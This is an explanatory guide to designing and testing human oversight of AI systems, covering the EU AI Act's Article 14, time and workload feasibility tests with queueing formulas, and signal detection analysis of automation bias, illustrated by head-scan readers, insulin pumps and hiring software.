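# Human oversight of AI systems: how to design it, test it and judge whether it is feasible

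## What human oversight of an AI system means

Human oversight of an AI system means watching the system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple hospital example. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). It highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the same scan and decides what goes into the report. If the tool has marked a harmless shadow or missed a bleed, the radiologist overrides it for that patient. Others oversee the tool less directly. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's accuracy drifts over time.

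Oversight can fail even when everyone involved means well. The radiologist may miss the tool's mistake, or "correct" an output that was right. For some systems, no person could do the job. Gaube and colleagues think the worst outcome is when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

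### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign it to particular people, train them for it and fit it into the organisation. A colleague who just happens to notice an odd scan is not an overseer under this definition.

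Monitoring means comparing what the system does with some benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening can mean switching the system off, but also correcting one output, halting a process, passing a decision to someone more senior, or having the developers retrain the system. The two activities form a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors again to see what the intervention did. The loop takes minutes for the radiologist, but for the safety officer it may take months and may end with a committee restricting the tool to certain groups of patients.

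Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer may also monitor a system's performance and make engineering decisions, but that these extra duties are not oversight. Gaube and colleagues count both as oversight. The broader definition is useful in practice because some faults show up only across many cases. For example, no single scan can show that a tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. But it also lets an organisation describe a quarterly report as oversight when nobody can help the patient being treated today.

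### In, on and over the loop

People usually describe the overseer's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person is *in the loop* when the system waits for their decision before acting. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or correct it. A person *over the loop* sets goals and limits and reviews results in aggregate.

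The same scan reader could work in any of these ways. If no finding enters the patient's record until a radiologist signs it, the radiologist is in the loop. If the tool moves urgent scans to the front of the queue by itself and the radiologist can move them back, the radiologist is on the loop. The committee that decides which patients the tool may assess is over the loop.

Terms for human oversight vary in meaning, so anyone reading a contract or a safety case should check what the writer means. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), found no standard terminology. It describes on-the-loop monitoring as optional, meaning that the system runs whether or not anyone is watching. The person assigned to monitor the system must still be required to watch it, or there is no oversight. Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee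 much either, since a radiologist who signs every finding without reading it is also in the loop.

### What the overseer is there to do

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an overseer can reduce harm, and they rank them by how much each demands.

- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This calls for situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.
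- **Error detection.** The system keeps working, and the person has to pick out its wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. This works only if the errors are detectable, the person is able to detect them, and the available intervention helps.
- **Synergy.** The person and the system together do better than either would alone. For this the overseer must leave the right outputs alone as well as correct the wrong ones.

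Catching errors is not enough for synergy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the tool reads 100 scans and gets 5 wrong. The radiologist catches 4 of the 5 errors but also overrides 6 of the 95 correct readings. Together they make 7 errors, where the tool alone would have made 5. A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy if the 4 errors caught were missed bleeds and the 6 mistaken overrides led only to unnecessary follow-up scans. The better the tool, the harder it is for the radiologist to avoid lowering accuracy. If the tool gets only 1 reading in 100 wrong, a single mistaken override cancels the benefit of catching that error.

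The evidence on synergy is mixed. Sterz and colleagues report critics' complaint that research has not shown how to reliably combine people and machines so that they do better together than either does alone. They also describe a design that has worked for certain tasks. The machine produces a set of candidate answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set contains only one answer, the system adopts it automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. Accuracy rose when people had to choose from the set, but a person restricted to a set that omits the correct answer cannot correct the error.

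### Robustness and controllability

Robustness and controllability are easy to confuse. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps working under faults, attacks and unfamiliar conditions. *Controllability* is how reliably a person can stop, correct or redirect the system in the time available.

Robustness and controllability can occur separately. A scan reader that stays accurate on new scanners, blurred images and patients unlike those in its training data is robust, but nobody can control it if the hospital has connected it so that its findings trigger treatment orders before anyone can cancel them. A factory robot that loses track of its position whenever the lighting changes is fragile, but if it stops immediately when someone presses a button, it is highly controllable as far as stopping goes.

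In TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) divide the subject into four areas:

- state observability and state transition, roughly whether one can tell what condition the system is in and how it moves from one condition to another
- the process of transferring control, and its cost
- the reaction to uncertainty during a transfer
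- ways of verifying and validating the whole

As the list shows, human oversight requires more than a stop button. A stop button can only stop the system, and stopping is not always safe. A patient whose automated insulin pump has stopped still needs insulin. Someone has to take over the dosing, which takes time and requires knowing how much the pump has already delivered.

An overseer can make the combination of person and machine more robust by catching failures the machine would not recover from alone, but only as far as the machine is controllable. Robustness in the machine also helps the overseer, because a system that fails slowly and visibly leaves more time to act. Robustness and controllability cannot substitute for each other, and a test of one is no evidence about the other.

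### Four conditions for effective oversight

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person in this position has to meet four conditions to reduce risk.

An overseer has *epistemic access* when they know well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace routinely ignores their objections. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough.

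*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can undermine it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Reprimanding the overseer won't fix this, because the problem is how the job is designed.

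*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests. Malice is the obvious reason an overseer might lack them. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system could overturn high rankings for applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives are probably a more common reason. A recruiter's duty to correct the software's unfairness conflicts with an instruction to invite the best-looking candidates, and an overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. McClune (2026) recounts in *AI's human in the loop means you* that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Grading answers is closer to training a system than to overseeing one, but people doing either may be tempted to let a machine do the checking.

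On this account, knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a hospital gives a radiologist no time to look at the scans and then blames the radiologist for a missed bleed, it assigns blame when the conditions for responsibility were not met.

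Sterz and colleagues say an overseer has "sufficient" knowledge when the overseer knows enough to achieve the objectives of the job, which is close to circular. They call the vagueness intentional, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This seems fair, but it means that the four conditions alone cannot show that a given arrangement is good enough. The conditions work best as a list of ways oversight can fail, which a designer can check before anyone switches the system on. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. An organisation needs both tests, because the second can reveal a failure only after people have been harmed.

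### The irony of automation

Automation itself can threaten these conditions. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial process control, where designers commonly automated the normal running of a plant and left the operator to deal with abnormal situations. Bainbridge argued that this can enlarge the problems with the human operator that designers had hoped to remove, and that the more advanced the control system, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

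People keep up a skill by using it. Once a machine handles the routine work, the person mostly watches, and both their manual skills and their feel for how the process behaves begin to fade. The person then has to take over the cases that are too hard for the machine, often with little time and no recent practice on easier ones. In the hospital, a radiologist who has spent years confirming an accurate tool's findings would have to read difficult scans unaided on the day the tool fails.

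Sterz and colleagues also note that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. Good performance makes mistakes harder to catch, because the overseer can then reasonably attend to other work. People have still caught machine errors in practice, and exposing trainees to a system's errors can help them spot such errors later, though the benefits of such measures have been inconsistent. An overseer's skill is not fixed, so it has to be maintained, and that costs money.

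### What European law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples, including software for sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit, as well as AI safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

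Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
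- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Union or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

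The five abilities mostly cover two of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, knowledge and power. They touch on self-control only through automation bias and leave out intentions. Article 26 of the Act fills part of the gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. McClune's complaint that nobody says who the person in the loop is therefore goes a little too far, since the law describes that person but leaves the deployer to find one.

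As of December 2026 the duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The scan reader, as a medical device, would most likely fall under the later date. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, not oversight.

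The amending regulation also narrows the duty. Machinery now comes under its own sector's law, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the oversight rules where sector law already gives equal protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to the model rather than to each unit, so if a private clinic bought a scan reader in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, Article 14 would not apply to it.

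## Defining the overseer's job and checking that it can be done in time

The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers and support them, but someone still has to specify what the overseers will do. "Monitor the system and intervene when necessary" is too vague to serve as a job description. Turning it into one takes five decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it. An automated insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes can illustrate them.

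1. What harm is the overseer there to prevent? If the wearer's blood sugar falls too low, they may have a seizure or lose consciousness. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.
2. What sign shows the harm coming? A sensor tracks glucose, and a steady fall usually shows up before the wearer is in danger.
3. Who watches for the sign, and when? It may be the wearer or, for a child, a parent or a school nurse.
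4. What may that person do without asking anyone? They may change a dose, suspend the pump or switch the automation off.
5. What does the system do if nobody answers? The pump might stop delivering insulin when it predicts a low. This is its safe fallback state, the thing it does by itself when no timely human answer comes.

With the second decision, designers cannot assume that the system will alert someone when it gets into difficulty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on regardless, unless its designers have built in a way of passing the case to a person. For example, software that assesses welfare claims should alert someone when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared, but it will do so only if somebody anticipated that conflict.

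The fifth decision is needed because nobody can guarantee that a person will respond to a request for input (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, *Let Me Take Over*, 2021). *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction), formally requires every rule that refers an action to a person to state how long the action can still be reversed. If the queue for human decisions is too slow for that window, the system refuses the action. Without such a limit, *SARC* classes the arrangement as only "deferred autonomy". Refusal works well for a purchase order but less well in air traffic control, where an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while a controller decides.

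Overseers with a vaguely defined job may start by redoing the AI's work. In a small experiment reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 82 student answers that an AI had already marked. They had 20 minutes to check the marks for errors, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they soon found unachievable and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits.

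On reflection, the participants suggested checking only some of the answers. They would check those with full points if they were worried about undeserved marks, or those just below the pass mark if they were worried about students failing unfairly. They also asked for a clearer account of their role. Two of the four groups designed a screen with no accept or reject button for each test, so that overseers would not slip back into grading. The workshops did not measure whether these designs catch more errors, but they suggest that telling experts to "oversee" is not enough to stop them redoing the original task.

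### A template for writing the job down

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording these decisions. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and has two layers. The *task layer* describes the task, the AI system, its users and their organisation. The *oversight layer* describes the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. One person can appear in both layers. The pump's wearer, for example, both uses and oversees the pump, and needs different information for each role.

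The oversight layer usually has to be divided again. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they cause harm. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. For each type, the designer specifies the four steps of the oversight loop: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. In the insulin case, Gaube and colleagues work through the real-time and systemic parts roughly as follows.

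| Step | Real-time: the wearer or a carer | Systemic: clinicians and the manufacturer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Glucose trend, insulin still active in the body, alarms, symptoms such as shakiness | Time spent in the target range and incident reports, every three months or after an incident |
| Assess the risk | Does the pump's advice fit how the wearer feels? Is the sensor accurate right now? | Is the software drifting? Do users misread the screen or tire of the alarms? |
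| Decide | Accept the advice, override it, check with a fingerstick or turn automation off | Follow clinical protocols and software design standards |
| Intervene | Change the dose, suspend the pump or confirm the reading by hand | Change settings, update the software or retrain users |

Filling in the table brings out knowledge that the overseer needs. For example, the sensor can give a falsely low reading, known as a "compression low", when someone lies on it. A wearer who knows this will do a fingerstick test before eating sugar they may not need. The table also exposes a gap in real-time monitoring, which Gaube and colleagues describe as continuous even though they note that the pump often adjusts insulin while the wearer sleeps. A sleeping wearer can't monitor the pump, so safety at night depends on the alarm waking them, or on what the pump does if they don't wake. The template's four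 steps have no line for the time budget or the fallback, and a designer would do well to add both.

Their hiring case concerns software that transcribes applicants' video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for people whose first language is not English, so suitable applicants may get low scores. When the team wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that responsibility would be diluted, with two formally appointed overseers each relying on the other to act.

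This could happen in the worked example, where the hiring manager has a tool that warns of transcription errors in a single interview, while a technician watches a dashboard for differences between groups. Suppose the software regularly mishears one accent. The manager may treat each bad transcript as a one-off and expect the dashboard to show any pattern, while the technician waits for the manager to report a problem. Neither has broken a rule, because their instructions let them decide for themselves when to intervene. A sharper instruction would name one person and one threshold, for instance by requiring the manager to assess the interview personally whenever the error rate passes 10%.

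A second overseer can still be worth having. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", one in which one person checks the other's decision and one in which both judge the case without seeing each other's answer. Judging independently gives each person less opportunity to rely on the other, but it roughly doubles the staff time per case.

### Fixed or variable autonomy

What the overseer may do depends on how much the system does alone. With *fixed autonomy*, the designer sets that level once. According to Methnani and colleagues, keeping a person in the loop suits complex or uncertain work that the machine handles badly alone, but waiting for a person at every step can create a bottleneck. Putting the person on the loop lets one supervisor oversee several assembly robots, provided the supervisor keeps track of them all. Where people are too slow to help, as when a car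 must brake to avoid a collision, the system may have to act without anyone able to intervene.

With *variable autonomy*, the system's freedom changes during use. The designer has to specify who can change it, what triggers a change and which aspects can change, such as the actions the system may take, the number of tasks it has or the information it can reach. In some designs only the person can make changes, while in others the system can too, for example by taking over when the person does not respond or is under extreme stress.

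Variable autonomy lets people focus their attention where the system needs it. But every change of level is a handover, so the overseer has to know which level the system is in, and testers have to check the transitions as well as the levels. Methnani and colleagues accept that assuming a person can take control immediately in a dangerous situation may lead to severe confusion and failure. A fixed arrangement is easier to teach and test, but it wastes attention when conditions are easy and may give too little when they are hard.

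Methnani and colleagues' main example is the Apple Card, for which Goldman Sachs supplied the credit-scoring system. Customers complained that it gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. Staff could say only that the algorithm had decided, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy would have let a person who understood the decision take it over. This may be right, but a well-staffed appeals desk with access to the system could have done much the same without changing the system's autonomy. The case is therefore better evidence for naming a responsible person than for variable autonomy.

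A middle course is to fix the level separately for each kind of action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain. This is probably the better starting point for most designers, because the overseer doesn't have to keep track of a changing level. But it relies on sorting the actions correctly, since no person will see an action in time if someone has wrongly labelled it reversible.

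### The time test

Once the job is on paper, the designer can check whether a person could do it. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervening still helps. The test is:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + communication delay ≤ time budget

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets out a careful version of this test for actions that plant staff take outside the control room during a fire. The available time runs from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts. Operators must complete both diagnosis and implementation in that time. Diagnosis means working out what is needed and deciding to do it. Implementation includes fetching tools, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked, which are easy to forget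 when the action is as simple as turning a valve.

If the remedy takes time to work, the last useful moment comes well before the harm. Suppose a child's pump raises an alarm 25 minutes before the child's blood sugar would become dangerously low, and that sugar needs 10 minutes to take effect. The time budget is then 15 minutes, not 25. A parent at work receives the alarm by phone and has to get the school nurse to act. Say the parent takes 3 minutes to notice, 1 to understand and 1 to decide. Reaching the nurse takes another 4 minutes, and the nurse needs 4 to find the child and give them juice. The total is 13 minutes, so the plan fits. But if the parent is in a meeting and notices the alarm after 6 minutes instead of 3, the total is 16 and the help comes too late. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

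The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would say that this plan is *feasible* but has not been shown to be *reliable*. An action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible, but to count as reliable it has to succeed at a high rate with different crews and under varying conditions. The Commission therefore wants extra time on top of what a demonstration takes, to allow for things a drill leaves out. Real operators meet locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke and broken radios, and they differ in strength, memory and response to stress. Fires also develop at different speeds, so the time available varies. For the same reason, a designer should not just add up average times, because a plan that fits the available time only on average will often fail.

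Deciding in advance how to respond can save time. The Commission distinguishes *reactive* actions, which need a diagnosis, from *preventive* ones, which staff carry out as soon as they have confirmed and located a fire. An overseer of an AI system could likewise have a standing instruction to suspend it whenever a particular alarm sounds. The overseer would then need almost no time to understand the situation and decide what to do, but some of the stoppages would be unnecessary.

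Some actions are needed sooner than an overseer can take them, whatever the instructions. According to a summary by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the American nuclear standard ANS-58.8 sets time requirements that a plant must meet before its safety analysis can count on an operator. It also gives criteria for deciding which actions must be automatic. AI designers could usefully copy the principle that a safety case should not count on a human action until someone has shown that there is time for it.

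### The workload test

An overseer who could handle any single case in time may still be too late because other cases are ahead of it. The workload test compares the work coming in with the staff time available:

share of staff time in use = (cases per hour × handling time) ÷ staff time per hour

Suppose a system refers 120 cases an hour to people, each case takes 90 seconds and four people are on duty. Each hour's cases take 3 hours of work and the staff have 4 hours available, so the staff are busy 75% of the time. If referrals double to 240 an hour, the four people can finish only 160, so the backlog grows by 80 cases an hour. The expected wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per hour, according to Little's law, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to queues for human review of AI output. A new case would therefore wait about half an hour after the first hour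 and about an hour after the second.

Long waits begin well before the staff are busy 100% of the time, because cases arrive unevenly. When several arrive together, some have to wait, and the staff cannot use earlier idle time to catch up. They can reduce the backlog only in the time they don't need for new cases. That is a quarter of their time when they are 75% busy but only a twentieth when they are 95% busy, so each backlog takes much longer to clear and the next rush often arrives before it is gone.

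The standard queueing formulas, assuming that cases arrive at random and that handling times vary considerably around 90 seconds, give these average waits before anyone starts on a case:

| Staff time in use | Cases per hour for four people | Four people sharing one queue | One person with a quarter of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 120 | 46 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| 90% | 144 | 3 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
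| 95% | 152 | 6.7 minutes | 28.5 minutes |

Increasing the load by about a quarter, from 120 to 152 cases an hour, makes the shared queue's average wait almost nine times as long. The time test has to include this wait. If each case has a time budget of 5 minutes, four people can probably handle most cases in time at 75%, but at 95% the average wait alone exceeds the budget. The table also shows the value of a shared queue. With separate queues, one person can be overloaded while a colleague has nothing to do.

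For one reviewer, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula that shows where the wait comes from. If ρ is the share of time in use and c is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean, then:

average wait = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × average handling time

The first factor is 3 when the reviewer is 75% busy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The second depends on how much cases differ in length, and Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI can make this worse even while it saves time on average. Most AI drafts need only a quick check, but some errors slip through and take a long time to repair. Suppose each check takes 1 minute and one case in 20 later needs another 10 minutes of repair. The average handling time is 90 seconds, so a manager who looks only at that average would see no difference from a workload in which every case takes exactly 90 seconds. Yet for a reviewer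 who is 75% busy, the average wait is 7 minutes with the occasional repairs and 2 minutes 15 seconds with the uniform cases.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that it can be rational for a busy reviewer to check less. Each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so as the queue grows, the reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spends less time on the others. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real reviewers, but it suggests that the workload test should use the time a proper check takes, measured when there is no queue. If managers use times recorded during a busy period instead, the test may show that staff can keep up when they are actually skipping or rushing checks.

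These formulas all assume that cases arise independently. But a shared cause can produce many cases at once, which an hourly average would not predict. A blackout in San Francisco, for example, left many driverless cars needing help at the same time. The workload test should therefore use the worst plausible hour as well as the typical one.

An organisation can also cap reviewers' load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum for each reviewer and level of risk, and tracking signs of strain such as how long cases have been queued and the time spent on each approval. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more reviewers. A cap on review time protects the quality of each review, but *Flow-by-Flow* points out that it does not by itself keep the backlog from growing. The system must also admit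 fewer cases. In the example above, with 240 cases an hour and room for 160, a third would have to go elsewhere or not happen.

An operator can also have too little work. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) treats operators as performing best when they are busy for an intermediate share of the time, and schedules rest whenever that share rises too high. Researchers estimate a "fan-out", the largest number of drones one person can control, from how long each drone stays active and how long the person spends interacting with it (*FleetScape*, 2026). But the number of machines per person is not a reliable guide to performance. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people who supervise delivery drones, argues that other features of the task probably predict their performance better. Passing the workload test shows that there are enough staff hours, but not that the staff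 will be alert or notice what matters.

### Responsibility without control

An organisation that appoints an overseer without running these tests will have someone to blame for any harm, but that person may be unable to prevent it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but the EDPS recounts that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. As a result, advisers often lacked the time or permission to carry out the human check that formally applied to every classification.

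In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had neglected her duty, but US crash investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to detect or prevent such distraction. Her job was mostly to watch the car drive itself, and the company relied on her to stay attentive.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and according to the EDPS they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without properly reviewing them. A job description that gives an overseer the right to stop a case should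 therefore also specify how managers will judge the overseer's work.

The overseer is the easiest person to blame after an accident, even when the job was impossible. The EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alarms than a controller could manage, instead of only asking why the controller missed one. That question is much easier to answer if the organisation wrote down the time budget and expected caseload beforehand, because investigators can then check whether anyone could have done the job before they judge how well this person did it.

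## Helping a person notice when the AI is wrong

An overseer with enough time can still miss an error. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing this problem with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily they report an output as wrong.

### Sensitivity and threshold

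The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags as wrong. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they flag. The hit rate means little by itself, since an overseer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

Suppose a radiologist checks the findings of the head-scan tool, and each finding looks more or less suspicious. Wrong findings look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If it is zero, the radiologist can't tell right findings from wrong ones at all. The *threshold*, written c, is how suspicious a finding has to look before the radiologist flags it. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

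d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A high threshold c means the radiologist flags only very suspicious findings. A sharper image might raise sensitivity. An instruction to flag anything doubtful lowers the threshold, so the radiologist catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

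### The break-even condition

Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. The radiologist catches 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 correct readings. The hit rate is 70%, the false alarm rate is 5%, and d′ is about 2.2, so the radiologist is fairly good at telling correct readings from wrong ones. But if every catch fixes an error and every wrongful override creates one, 6 old errors remain and 49 new ones are added, which raises the total from 20 to 55.

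To see when oversight helps, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Without an overseer, the error rate is p. With one, it is the errors missed plus the errors created, or p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F. The second figure is smaller than the first only if:

H × p > F × (1 − p)

The overseer must fix more outputs than they spoil. This happens only when the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate exceeds the number of right outputs for each wrong one. In the example there are 49 right outputs for each wrong one, but the radiologist's hit rate is only 14 times the false alarm rate. If the tool were wrong 10% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed only 9, and the same radiologist would cut the errors from 100 to 75.

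The radiologist could also be more selective. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, which comes to this if correct decisions earn no separate reward:

required strength of evidence = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely a wrong finding is to look this suspicious than a correct one. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the radiologist should override only when this ratio reaches 49. In the example, they override at about 3. Assuming that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and correct findings, a threshold of 49 would catch about 5 of the 20 errors and wrongly override about 2 correct readings. That would leave about 17 errors, 3 fewer than the tool makes alone. If a missed bleed does about 15 times as much harm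 as a wrongful override, the radiologist's existing threshold is about right. Overseers therefore need to know roughly how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

False alarms also do less damage if flagging a case doesn't itself change the decision. In the example, a colleague could look at all 63 findings the radiologist flags before anyone changes a diagnosis, so a false alarm would mostly take up the colleague's time.

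### Why people miss errors

Automation bias lowers the hit rate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The gap between the figures probably exaggerates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it also includes any help from correct ones. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and 30% wrong is a high error rate for a medical product.

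Overseers can also lose *vigilance*, or sustained attention. The safety driver in the Uber crash was watching television, but people can pay less attention even while looking at the right screen. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the tool failed to mark. The median reader detected 71% of these without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47) and stayed on each for less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

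These changes in looking are small compared with the fall in detection, so inattention may be only part of the explanation. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. The experiment can't show whether attention fades over a long shift, but it does suggest that the tool's missed cancers are harder to catch than its false marks. When the tool wrongly marked healthy breasts, readers cleared more of them than they had without it (39% against 21%). Chen's team advises vendors to minimise missed cancers because readers may dismiss false marks, though more marks also mean longer reading times.

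*Anchoring* means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting it too little. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people had no AI, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. A hit meant spotting a theme that was present.

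People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their decision threshold, c, was 0.19 lower than that of the group without AI, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the change. In a forensic laboratory, a lower threshold could mean more false accusations. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so professionals may behave differently.

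### When the error is discrimination

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, but an overseer can detect them only after choosing a standard of fairness. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single decision, because there may be a good reason to prefer a particular man to a particular woman.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination by an AI adviser (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had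 done well.

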